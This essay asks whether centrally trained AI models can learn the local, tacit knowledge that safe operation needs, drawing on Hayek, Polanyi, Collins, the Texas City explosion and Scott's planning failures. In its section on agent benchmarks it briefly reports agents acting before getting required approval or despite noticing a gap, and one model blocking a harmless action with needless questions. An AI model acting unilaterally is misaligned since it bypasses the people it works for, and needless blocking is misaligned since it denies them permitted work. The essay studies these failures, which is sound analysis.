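# Can centrally trained AI systems acquire the local tacit knowledge that safe operation requires?

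## Local tacit knowledge, central training and safe operation

Developers train a general-purpose AI model once, on data from many sources, and then run identical copies of it for hospitals, refineries, taxi fleets and software firms. Each of these workplaces is a *site* with its own equipment, people and habits. Part of what keeps a site safe is knowledge that its long-serving staff have but nobody has written down. Whether a centrally trained model can learn this knowledge matters wherever such a model runs equipment, advises on patients or changes a company's software. Doubts about this long predate AI models. In the mid-twentieth century, the economist Friedrich Hayek and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that nobody can gather all useful knowledge in one place or put all of it into words.

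### Tacit knowledge and local knowledge

Explicit knowledge is what someone has written down, or easily could, in a way that a person elsewhere would understand. Tacit knowledge is what people use but have not put into words, and in some cases cannot. Local knowledge holds for one place, group or period.

Tacitness and localness are separate properties of knowledge. Riding a bicycle is tacit but not local, because hardly any rider can explain how they stay upright, yet the skill works in any city. A door code is local, since it opens only one door, but it can easily be written down. The hard cases for central training are both tacit and local, such as a crew's unspoken sense that a particular boiler sounds wrong. The crew can't describe it to the developer, and data from other boilers is a poor substitute.

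The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, which are hard to acquire for different reasons. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could tell but have not told. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, like balance on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and a person picks it up by living among its members. Collins's standard example is the rules of a language. Cycling in traffic takes some collective knowledge as well as balance, because a rider has to read what other road users expect.

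The three kinds of tacit knowledge differ in how fully they could be written down. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers of the book, describes relational knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping it secret, or may not mention it because they don't realise the newcomer lacks it. Somatic knowledge is harder to write down, but science could in principle do it. Collins sees no way to write down collective knowledge at present, but allows that somebody may one day find one.

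The kinds are difficult to tell apart in practice because they mostly occur together and feel the same to the person who lacks them. Even the relational kind can be odd. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) returns to an example that Collins first studied in the 1970s, the early builders of the TEA laser, a type of pulsed gas laser. Those who worked from the circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which kept its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) low enough for the laser to have a chance of working. Builders could follow the habit without understanding inductance. The explanation was published later, but by then,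 as Collins and Thorne point out, the field had new unwritten habits.

### Work as written and work as done

Tacit knowledge matters to safety because procedures never fully describe the work. Safety researchers distinguish *work-as-imagined*, everyone's assumptions about how a job should go, from *work-as-done*, how it actually goes. Written procedures are the most visible form of work-as-imagined. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) explains that the two differ because people usually write plans and procedures away from the workplace, without current knowledge of its daily activity, and for conditions they suppose will hold. Hollnagel thinks it is impossible even in principle to prescribe work precisely. Chip-making and pharmaceutical plants come closest, and they spend heavily to keep conditions within narrow limits.

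*The realities of procedure deviance* (Mendoza, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 26 operators at one site of a large chemical company and 13 administrators across several of its sites. The operators said they departed from procedures about 31% of the time on average, while the administrators guessed about 20%. Neither average deserves much weight, because the answers were self-reported, ranged from 0 to 90%, and came from a single company. It is more telling that three administrators who took their estimates from internal error reports averaged 5%. Seven operators also named their work group as an influence on how they departed from procedure, and no administrator did. An AI system that learned this company's work from its manuals and error reports would learn the administrators' view of it, or one that understates departures from procedure even more.

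Crews are not always right to depart from the manual. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), compares the crew's actions that day with five years of computer records. The written procedure called for filling a distillation tower until its level transmitter read 50%. The transmitter could measure only a five-foot span near the bottom of the 170-foot tower. In 15 of the 19 startups on record, including the last, the crew let the liquid rise above that span and then could not readily tell how much the tower held.

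Veteran operators had taught the others to run the tower high because the level swung violently during startup, and losing it altogether could wreck the furnace. This local knowledge was largely unwritten, and the CSB concluded that operators knew the danger of too little liquid but were unaware of the danger of too much. On the day of the accident, liquid flowed into the tower for three hours while none flowed out. Management had allowed the procedure to fall out of date, so the crew treated it as loose guidance. Engineers and supervisors told investigators that they knew nothing of the deviations, although the computer records were available. A model that had learned the crew's practice perfectly would have overfilled the tower too. Safe operation therefore requires only some of what local operators do, and someone has to work out which habits those are.

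### What central training gives a model

In pretraining, a developer feeds a model a very large pooled collection of text and other data and adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that data well. Every site then receives the same weights. The *context window* is the amount of material the model can take in at one time, including its instructions and any documents. *Retrieval* means finding relevant documents when a question is asked and adding them to the context window. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of data.

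Pretraining does give a model a kind of tacit knowledge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, on which a system has tacit knowledge if it contains implicit rules that cause its behaviour, and argues that language models can meet it. Davies's definition concerns a system's inner workings, while Collins asks how knowledge passes from one person to another. But it shows that a model is not prevented from learning a rule just because nobody wrote it down. If a practice leaves enough traces in the pooled data, a model can learn it from them, much as a child learns grammar without a grammar book.

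Local practice leaves few traces, and most are in speech rather than the writing that models learn from. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists form judgements about what to take seriously by talking in small closed groups. They accept that models can now handle speech, and even imagine placing one inside an expert community to learn as Collins did over 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. Their objection is therefore partly about access, which an employer could provide. They also argue that people learn from talk in a structured order, first in general training and then in the specialist group, and that a collection of recordings lacks this order.

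### Before arrival, on site, or not at all

The question in the title can be read in two ways, and the answers may differ. One reading is whether a model's weights can already contain the local knowledge when it is deployed. The other is whether a general model can learn it on site from documents, conversation, observation and correction, which is all we expect of a new engineer.

*Knowledge Activation* (2026) lists the local knowledge that engineers in software firms need to learn: the reasons behind old design decisions, deployment steps specific to one firm's servers, and team conventions passed on only by word of mouth. This knowledge separates a long-serving engineer from an equally skilled newcomer. When an AI agent (a model that uses tools to take actions over many steps) lacks it, senior engineers have to supply it by hand. A larger context window helps only if someone can put the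 knowledge into it. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) attributes this problem to the lack of an accessible, current and relevant representation of what the organisation knows.

A system without the local knowledge could still be safe if it recognised that something was missing and then stopped, asked, or kept to a narrower *operating domain*, meaning the places and conditions in which people permit it to work. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, refine this idea with the term *suspension*, for a state in which a system has identified what a decision depends on but lacks that information for the case at hand. The instruction "Escalate when you cannot tell whether this customer wants sympathy or a refund" specifies what the human must find out, whereas "Send complex cases to a human" gives both the system and the human little guidance. Their proposal is conceptual, with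 no experiment to support it, and it assumes that somebody has already discovered what the decision depends on.

Current models are not good at judging when to seek help. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) cites results from HiL-Bench, a benchmark on which leading models passed 75–89% of tasks when they had full information but 4–24% when they had to make that judgment themselves. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with an uninterpretable placeholder and let models either act or ask. Some responses acknowledged that the task was missing but went ahead anyway, so noticing a gap does not always stop a model from acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes cases of "safety-by-luck", in which a model overlooked an ambiguity and happened to choose the less dangerous interpretation. It also describes a model that asked too much, blocking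 a harmless action with needless questions.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent and most realistic test. It gave agents a simulated working day among colleagues played by other language models. Across eleven leading models, agents passed 92.8% of the checks whose difficulty was technical and 69.7% of those whose difficulty came from the people around the work. In one task the agent, acting as a television programming director, had to get the sales manager's agreement before offering an advertiser a replacement slot. The best agent, Astra 6.2, did so in one run and made the offer too early in the other two. More reasoning cut failures to act by 30% but failures to hold back by only 10%. Even so, the average agent outscored professionals who did the same workdays on everything except discretion, where it did no better. However, Barres and colleagues made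 sure that an agent could find out everything it needed (the advertiser's contract was in its files), which may not be possible at a real site.

### A chemical works in frost

In an invented example, the operators at a small chemical works know that the level gauge on one tank reads low in frost, and that they must never close a certain outlet valve first when they shut the unit down. The shutdown procedure lists the valves but doesn't give an order for closing them. Years ago, contractors removed a relief line that protected the pipe behind that valve, and the drawings still show it. Most of the present crew avoid closing the valve first but have forgotten why.

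| What the crew knows | Kind | Recorded? | How fast it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge reads low in frost | Local, relational | Not in the procedure; old gauge and flow readings contain the pattern | Stable for years, then gone the day someone replaces the gauge |
| Never close the outlet valve first | Local, relational, with the reason mostly forgotten | Control logs show the order but no reason | Holds until someone alters the pipework; the habit may outlast the danger |
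| How a stiff handwheel feels when its valve has fully closed | Local, somatic | No | Drifts with wear |
| How bad a night must be before anyone wakes the manager | Local, collective | The call-out rule is on paper; its working meaning is not | Shifts with each new crew or manager |
| The tank's high-level alarm setting | Local, explicit | Yes | Changes when management revises it |

The gauge is a fairly easy case, even though the knowledge about it is local and tacit. Pretraining can supply the general lesson because guidance on cold weather is public. The CSB's *Preparing Equipment and Instrumentation for Cold Weather Operations*, for example, warns that freezing water can make instruments fail. No public source identifies this gauge or the size of its error, but a model on site could discover both without being told, by comparing the gauge's readings over several winters with the measured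 flow into and out of the tank. If it had no winter data, frost would still be a cue to distrust the reading and ask an operator to check.

The valve case is much worse. General engineering knowledge and the drawings lead to the wrong conclusion that the order doesn't matter. The logs show that the crew has always used one order, but they would show the same thing if the order were only routine. They contain no failure to learn from, and testing the other order would cause the accident. In Li and Zhao's terms, the works has recorded where its practice holds but never the concrete case where the alternative goes wrong. That case may survive only in the memory of one operator close to retirement, who would explain it in a minute if asked. But the documents look complete, so nothing prompts anyone to ask.

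In the valve case, a system that relies on detecting gaps in its knowledge may not detect this one until the pipe bursts. The works could instead restrict the system in advance, for instance to shutdown sequences that already appear in the logs. That rule would keep the outlet valve safe here, but at Texas City a similar rule would have approved filling the tower past the top of the gauge.

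## Why some knowledge was thought impossible to centralise, 1945 to the 1990s

### Hayek's case against the planning board

Hayek was writing during a dispute over whether socialist planning could work. Around 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises had argued that a state without markets for machines and materials would have no prices for them, and so no way to compare one use of them with another. In the 1930s the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that planners could use prices too. In Lange's scheme, a planning board would set prices, raising them for goods in short supply and lowering them for goods in surplus.

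By 1945, both sides accepted that a complex economy needs prices of some kind. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how planners would get their facts. No single person knows everybody's preferences and every available resource. If someone did, finding the best use of the resources would be pure logic, and economists had already worked out the mathematics. But the facts are spread among separate people, whose knowledge is incomplete and often contradictory, so an economist who assumes that the planner has them all skips the hard part of the problem.

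Hayek conceded that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. His case rested instead on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", in which almost everyone has some advantage over everyone else. A shipper knows which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty. Someone in a factory knows that a machine is idle, or that spare stock could cover an interruption in supplies. This knowledge is local but mostly explicit, since the shipper could say in one sentence which ships have room.

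Hayek argued that people couldn't simply report such facts to the centre because a central authority would have to receive them as statistics. Statisticians produce totals by ignoring small differences and counting items as one resource, although differences in location, quality and other details may matter a great deal for a particular decision. To take an invented example, a report that lists forty idle pumps doesn't show that six are the wrong size for the job and ten are two days' drive away.

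The facts also go out of date. Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because things change, and that a planning board would have a far easier task if it could fix its plans for years ahead. He argued that national totals stay steady because people adjust their arrangements every day. When one supplier fails to deliver, for example, another steps in at once. A board that collected all the facts before issuing orders would act too late, so he concluded that the decision has to rest with the "man on the spot".

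That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek's solution was the price system. If tin becomes scarce, its users need to know only that it now costs more, not whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. They use less and makers of substitutes produce more, though hardly anyone involved knows the cause.

Two qualifications in Hayek's essay matter for later technology. He allowed that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same result as the market, so his objection is practical rather than logical. He also wrote that society can use local knowledge only if the decision is left to the person who has it or is made with that person's active cooperation. The second option leaves room for an outsider to make the decision if local people are willing to help.

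### Polanyi on knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi developed his argument about tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Its best-known statement, from the later book, is that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). The argument concerns a single person and would hold even if that person had unlimited time and a willing listener.

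Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. A person hammering a nail watches the nail and uses the feeling of the handle against their palm to guide the blow, without attending to that feeling for its own sake. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Polanyi called the clues we rely on the *proximal* term and the thing we attend to the *distal* term. Tacit knowing is the act of integrating the clues into a whole. Polanyi found the same act in seeing an object, exercising a skill and discovering a scientific theory.

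So people can describe what they attend to, but may be unsure of what they rely on, or not know it at all. Paying closer attention doesn't easily fix this. According to Polanyi, focusing wholly on one clue destroys its meaning, because its meaning lay in what it contributed to the whole. A pianist who starts watching their fingers is likely to stumble. People can't attend to some clues at all. For example, they rely on the contractions of their eye muscles to see, but don't feel the contractions themselves.

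Polanyi accepted that studies of a worker's movements can pick out some parts of a skill and that this may help in training. But the learner still has to put the parts back together, so even a complete list of them would not be the skill. This claim is much stronger about instructions than about learning. An apprentice who can't get the skill from a manual can still get it by practising alongside a master, and the argument doesn't show that only a human could learn that way.

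### Cost, speed and what can be said at all

Hayek's premises about scattered facts and crude statistics concern the cost of transmission. In 1945, sending millions of separate facts to one office and processing them there was so expensive that the office had to rely on totals. Cheap sensors, storage and networks weaken both premises, because a computer can pass on individual records without adding them up.

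His premise about change concerns speed. Faster networks help here too, and a copy of an AI model running at a site can act on current readings without waiting for orders from a distant board. But its weights don't reflect anything that has changed since it was trained, so that information has to reach it some other way.

Only Polanyi's premise is about whether people can put what they know into words. A faster connection doesn't help someone pass on a clue they can't describe. A learner that works from the performance and its results would help, because it wouldn't need the performer's explanation. Different inventions could therefore undermine Hayek's and Polanyi's arguments, and whether a particular piece of knowledge can be centralised depends on which obstacle applied to it. Several sociologists and an anthropologist investigated this between the 1970s and the 1990s.

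### Building from instructions

One way to test Polanyi's claim is to give competent people a written description of something and see whether they can make it. Collins (1974) did roughly this in *The TEA Set*, a study of the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members in depth and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain. The laser suited the study because the contacts were recent, the parts were visible, and a working laser was easy to recognise.

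Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. Apart from the inventors, the laboratories in his study learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Two people described trying and failing to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Even after contact with a successful group, a laboratory's first attempt often failed and more visits followed.

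Rivalry was part of the reason. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask didn't learn what they needed. But laboratories that wanted to help often didn't know what made their own lasers work. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that tried to machine them that exactly couldn't overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely. Collins estimated that the British groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

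Almost all of this knowledge could be put into words, but nobody had done so. "Banister rail will do" is a short sentence, but nobody could have written it before somebody tried banister rail. A later journal article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. When members of one American university laboratory set out to follow it, they still began by phoning the authors to check that the tolerances were right. Collins also warned that he had picked a field where the effect would be easy to see. In an established field, physicists would have absorbed the necessary skills during their training, but the laser was new.

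Nuclear weapons design is a harder test, because the design laboratories spent decades making their knowledge explicit, much of it in computer programs. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that explicit knowledge was not enough. They suggested that if design stopped for so long that no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to redo much of the inventing.

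The version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The first plan was for 18 scientists and 20 assistants, because the physics seemed nearly complete and the rest looked like simple practical work. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only. The designers said their computer programs were approximations and that it took judgment to know when to trust them. New designers acquired this judgment by working with senior ones, and needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

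The history of later programmes supports the same conclusion. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of an American weapon, and British scientists had colleagues who had worked on it. Both tried to copy it, and both took longer than the original project. But as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, these programmes also had to produce their own nuclear material, with different resources and degrees of urgency, so the time they took can't show how hard the design work was. The first team may also have lacked explicit knowledge that engineers in other fields already had.

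The interviews have a different weakness. Some designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress judgment that only testing could train. However, the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and the laboratories' computing specialists did not claim that their programs were enough. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that after testing ended, senior managers still held that the weapons' reliability depended on expert judgment. They said that simulations and smaller experiments now trained and tested that judgment as explosions once had, though others dispute this.

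Some of the knowledge in this case changed too fast for a textbook, and some was probably not worth anyone's time to write down. A small part seems tacit in Polanyi's sense. For example, engineers tried several instruments for one inspection during production and found none as good as the human eye.

### Spoken, but not written down or not heard

Xerox's photocopier technicians constantly put their knowledge into words, mostly in speech. The anthropologist Julian Orr joined the company's Palo Alto research centre in 1979 to provide technical support and was studying its repair staff by 1984, according to the publisher Works in Progress. Orr, whose book *Talking about Machines* appeared in 1996, found that technicians solved their most baffling problems by discussing them, and that the most instructive part of these discussions was the "war story", an account of how someone had worked through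 an earlier fault. Technicians often knew many facts about a machine but could not form a diagnosis from them. Telling stories about more or less similar machines helped them try arranging the facts differently.

Technicians told each other the stories over coffee, in warehouse break rooms and on the phone. Project Zero (2004), a research group at Harvard, describes how Xerox's chief scientist, John Seely Brown, came to regard these conversations as an important part of the technicians' professional learning, though the company was facing severe budget cuts and a manager could easily have seen them as wasted time. Orr's study was an ethnography, so it is good evidence of how technicians reached a diagnosis, but not of how much worse they would have done without the stories.

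The technicians told these stories aloud, so the knowledge in them could be put into words. Recording the stories in a central archive might still have lost something. A technician chose a story because it resembled the fault that he or she and a colleague were looking at, and could leave out whatever any colleague already knew. An archive would hold hundreds of stories, and a newcomer would have to work out which ones fitted the machine at hand.

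In Cumbria, in north-west England, people with local knowledge did try to share it with central government. After the Chernobyl reactor accident, rain in early May 1986 left radioactive caesium on upland Britain. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales for three weeks. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) explains why officials expected three weeks to be enough. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, so the level in their meat halves about every 12 days and should fall by about 70% in three weeks. In mid-May, officials had found lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram (a measure of radioactivity). A 70% fall would bring that to about 450, well below the limit of 1,000.

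The calculation works only if the lambs take in no more caesium. Government scientists assumed that the soil would keep it out of new grass, as research on lowland clay soils had found. But the hills have acid, peaty soils in which caesium stays available to plant roots, so the lambs went on eating it. In July the government made the ban indefinite. The restrictions at first covered more than 4 million sheep on some 9,000 farms, and the government lifted the last of them only in June 2012. Machine-learning researchers would call the mistake a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to build a model and the conditions in which it is used.

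The farmers probably could not have corrected this mistake themselves. They worked on the peat every day, but how caesium behaves in it is a question of chemistry. Wynne notes in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) that scientists had studied such soil for erosion and for how deep material sank into it, but not for the chemical behaviour of caesium. That had to be measured on the hills, and neither the experts' general model nor the farmers' experience could replace the measurement.

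Wynne's interviews with the farmers showed what they did know. Scientists had spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on test plots and fenced sheep in to compare the results. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hillsides would lose condition if penned, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. The farmers also knew that conditions differed between farms in a single valley, and even within one farm. Official advice treated larger areas as uniform, and so lost the kind of detail that Hayek had complained was missing from statistics.

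The farmers put this knowledge into words, but the scientists did not act on it. Some of the farmers' other skills were harder to state. A farmer choosing the right day to sell lambs weighed price trends, the state of the pasture, signs of disease, the condition of the ewes and the family's need for cash. In 1998 the political scientist James Scott called this kind of practical skill *metis*.

Wynne relied heavily on the farmers' accounts. Nisbet also concludes that the government ignored the farmers' expertise, but draws partly on Wynne. Relations improved as farmers helped monitoring teams measure their sheep, discussed the results with them, and came to trust scientists from a nearby research institute who were open about what they didn't know. The food agency ended the restrictions because a new assessment found that people who ate the lamb would receive a very low dose, not because of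 local knowledge.

### Unsayable, or too expensive to write down?

Most of the knowledge in these four cases could have been written down once somebody had recognised it. This partly supports an objection from economists, who argue that much so-called tacit knowledge is merely uncodified. In their view, people leave it unwritten because writing it down costs money and would benefit too few readers, and it would stop being tacit if writing became cheap enough or the number of readers grew.

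The laser fits this account fairly well. While only a few laboratories wanted one, nobody had much reason to write full instructions. As interest grew, the detailed article appeared, and two Canadian firms bought patent rights and began to manufacture lasers. A laboratory that bought one no longer needed to know how to build it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as people systematise their skills or build them into machines. Yet the firms that paid for the laser designs received continuing advice from the inventors as well as engineers' drawings, so the documents alone were apparently not enough, even for paying customers.

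The objection is weaker where nobody knows what to write. Before anyone had tried banister rail, paying an author could not have produced the advice to use it. Money could have paid for more experiments, but their cost is much harder to predict than the cost of writing up what people already know.

Another problem is that there is no clear point at which to stop writing rules down. Collins gives the example of the *x* in a school equation. A pupil has to know that *x* usually means the same in chalk as in print, whatever the day of the week, but that a capital *X* may mean something else. Anyone who tries to write down all such rules ends up with something like a list of every past use of *x*, and the pupil still can't work out from it how to treat the next one. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a specialist who says that completely specifying every product and process in manufacturing would be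 "an infinite task", so even the fullest specification leaves some things to the worker's common knowledge.

A writer has to specify only what the reader doesn't already know. An experienced laser builder might have needed one sentence about the electrodes, while a novice would have needed a book and then probably a visit. The effort of codifying knowledge therefore depends on the reader. A model trained on a vast amount of technical writing starts with much of the common knowledge that authors leave out, so a short note may be enough for it.

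People are least likely to write down local knowledge, even in a short note. Instructions for building a laser are useful to every laboratory that wants one, so somebody eventually has a reason to write them. A note about the soil on one farm, or the gauge on one tank, is useful only there. The people there mostly know it already, and a distant developer couldn't use it at other sites, so neither has much reason to pay to have it written down.

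## Central plans that failed, and what Scott concluded from them in 1998

Governments have often carried out plans without the local knowledge that nobody had paid to write down. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James Scott asked why so many grand plans to improve people's lives ended badly. He argued that officials can't govern a place they don't understand, so they reduce a forest, a farm or a city to the few features that matter for their purpose, such as saleable timber or taxable grain. Scott called this making a place *legible*. Officials then act on the simplified version, and often rebuild the real place to match it. In doing so, they remove things their records left out, including some that had kept the place working.

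### A forest rebuilt to match its tables

Scott's opening case is scientific forestry, which developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. Officials there were worried about a wood shortage and wanted a predictable income from the forests. Until then, foresters had divided a forest into equal plots, one for each year the trees took to grow, and cut one plot a year. But the most valuable trees were spread unevenly and the maps were poor, so the income was hard to plan around.

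Johann Gottlieb Beckmann devised a better way to count trees. His assistants walked side by side through a sample plot, marking every tree with a nail whose colour matched one of five tree sizes. Subtracting the leftover nails from the starting number gave the count for each size. Mathematicians worked out how much saleable wood a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, of each size contained. With tables of these figures and some field checks, a forester could closely estimate the stock and future yield of a whole forest.

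The tables covered only what earned the state money. They left out the leaves peasants fed to their animals, the bark they made into medicines and the fallen branches they gathered for fencing. These omissions did little harm while the tables only described the forest, but foresters then began to create forests that were easier to count. They cleared the underbrush and dead wood, cut the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Crews with little experience could look after such a forest by following a few written rules. Norway spruce and Scotch pine replaced old forests in which about three-quarters of the species had been broadleaved.

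For one generation of trees, the new forests reversed the decline in the wood supply and raised income from the land, and foresters in France, Britain's colonies and the United States adopted the method. Peasants lost their grazing and medicines early on, but the damage to the timber took about a century to become clear because a single crop could need eighty years to mature. Many stands of pure spruce grew much worse in the second generation than in the first. An authority whom Scott quotes put the loss at 20 to 30% of production, which is serious but well short of *Waldsterben* (forest death), Scott's word for the worst cases.

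Scott argues that the first spruces had lived off soil built up over a long time by the old mixed forest. When foresters cleared away litter and dead wood, they removed the material that would have renewed the soil, along with many of the insects, birds and mammals that help to make soil. Storms could flatten trees of a single age more easily, and pests that specialised in spruce multiplied. Foresters tried to put back some of what they had removed, but they went on planting one species. They hung nest boxes in place of hollow trees, and schoolchildren tended ant colonies raised for the purpose.

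Consulting the peasants better would not have prevented this. They could have listed dozens of uses for the trees, but there is no sign that they knew how fungi, insects and dead wood kept the soil fertile, and Scott notes that scientists still don't fully understand it. A model trained on everything people know about a site could also miss such a dependency, and good early results would not reveal the mistake.

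### Collective farms and planned villages

Scott found a similar pattern in plans for people. He blamed *high modernism*, his name for the belief that experts can redesign society from the centre using general scientific rules. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), a review of Scott's book, the economist Bradford DeLong describes how Scott traced this belief in the Soviet Union back to Lenin. Lenin thought the party already had the scientific theory it needed, so it should instruct the workers and had nothing to learn from them. He wanted thousands of people in large-scale industry to obey one person's will at work.

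From the end of 1929, Stalin's government forced peasant households to give up their land and animals to large collective farms. Officials had found it hard to count or tax millions of small holdings, whose owners could hide grain. On collective farms, the state could decide what people grew, how much they earned and how much of the harvest it took. But the people who knew each field no longer decided how to use it, and many peasants killed their animals rather than surrender them. The state went on taking grain as harvests fell, and millions of people died in the famine of 1932–33.

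Scott thought that collective farms had failed badly at production but had given the government the grain and political control it wanted. The farms are therefore weaker evidence than the forests about the effects of planners' ignorance. Some of the harm came from planners who didn't understand farming, but some came from a government that was prepared to let peasants starve.

Tanzania is a better test because its government meant to help the people it moved. President Julius Nyerere argued that the state could never bring schools, hospitals, clean water or electricity to households scattered across the countryside. Between 1973 and 1976 his government moved about five million people into new villages, many against their will. Nyerere also thought the government might sometimes have to make farmers grow a set area of a crop until they saw that it was profitable.

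Some families ended up on poor soil, or beside a road on land that didn't suit their crops. Others now lived too far from their fields to watch over them and control pests. Crowding people and livestock together encouraged cholera and animal diseases, and making herders bring their cattle to one place damaged the grazing. The farmers kept their skills, but much of what they knew was about land they no longer farmed. Villagisation did less harm than it might have because the state was too weak to enforce it fully. Peasants fled, smuggled, traded unofficially and worked as slowly as they could.

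Scott believed the planners followed a picture of how a modern village should look, with little evidence that farming would go well there. His urban example of planning by appearance is Brasília, Brazil's planned capital, where the designers tried to separate homes, offices, leisure and traffic. Scott compared meeting a friend in its enormous central square to meeting one in the Gobi desert.

### Four conditions for disaster

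Scott didn't think that simplification was enough to cause disasters on the Soviet or Tanzanian scale. Every modern state needs maps, a census and tax records. In his account, the worst disasters combined four conditions:

- administrative simplification of nature and society
- a high-modernist ideology
- an authoritarian state that is willing and able to impose its design by force
- a civil society too weak to resist.

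The German forests don't fit this list of conditions very well. The foresters simplified, were confident, and had the state's power behind them, but people living nearby went on grazing animals and taking firewood, and the timber suffered anyway. The conditions explain how a planner's mistake becomes a human catastrophe better than they explain why the planner makes it.

The planners lacked metis, the skill that comes from long experience of a particular place or craft. Scott argued that every formal scheme depends on informal practices that it doesn't account for and can't create. One of his examples is the work-to-rule, a protest in which employees follow every regulation exactly and so nearly halt work. An AI system that had learned only a site's written rules would always operate this way.

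### Whether Scott only repeated Hayek

DeLong admired Scott's book but complained that Hayek had made its central points decades earlier. The index has a few references to Hayek, but DeLong found nothing about the 1945 essay that made the argument most directly. He suspected Scott was afraid of being taken for a free-market libertarian. DeLong, who describes himself as a liberal Keynesian and a social democrat, thought one could accept Hayek's case against central planning without accepting the rest of Hayek's politics.

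The two arguments overlap but concern different kinds of knowledge. As Reamer (2024) points out in *Markets and Metis*, Hayek wrote mostly about facts that are easy to state, while metis is knowing how to farm a particular piece of land or navigate a particular river. A shipowner can learn from a rise in freight rates that cargo space is scarce, but not how to handle the ship. Reamer also observes that Hayek cared much more about whether society used scattered knowledge than about whether that knowledge survived.

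Scott denied that his evidence supported unrestricted markets. He thought that large companies, much like states, destroy metis by standardising their work. Reamer adds that a price is a drastic simplification. Hayek praised prices for this, and compared a producer watching them to an engineer watching a few dials. But someone buying eggs in a supermarket can't tell from the price how the hens lived, while someone buying from a neighbour can go and look. Managers may also choose methods they can monitor over methods that rely on workers' skill. Scott argued that this can raise profits even when it makes the work less efficient, because it gives managers more control.

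DeLong called Scott's claim about markets "at best undemonstrated". He saw metis everywhere in large companies, from the flick of the wrist that gets a barcode past a supermarket scanner to the skill that pilots build up in simulators. He thought that companies that try to turn workers into automatons usually fail and lose business to rivals that value skill. He also pointed out that Scott didn't regret every lost skill, since few people who have matches want to go back to lighting fires with flint.

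DeLong's reply works only if a company's failure becomes obvious while rivals that kept the skill are still in business. Reamer doubts this always happens. A practice may look wasteful because it protects against rare trouble, and competition can eliminate it before the trouble arrives. The spruce forests fit this worry, since the first crop was so profitable that there was little effort to restore mixed forests. Neither writer measures how common the problem is, but it seems more likely with safety than with most other things companies sell. Serious accidents are rare, so a company could go for years without learning what a retired operator used to prevent.

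### Central rules that save lives and local habits that cost them

Scott chose his cases because they failed, so they can't show how often central plans fail. DeLong asks why he began with German forests rather than with English farming, where systematic experiments had led to a sophisticated understanding of crop rotation and soil nutrients.

Vaccination against smallpox is an even better counterexample. Health workers around the world gave people much the same vaccine, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated. A standard vaccine worked because people's immune systems respond to it in broadly the same way everywhere. But from the late 1960s, many programmes moved from vaccinating whole populations towards finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it, so they needed local knowledge of where the cases were.

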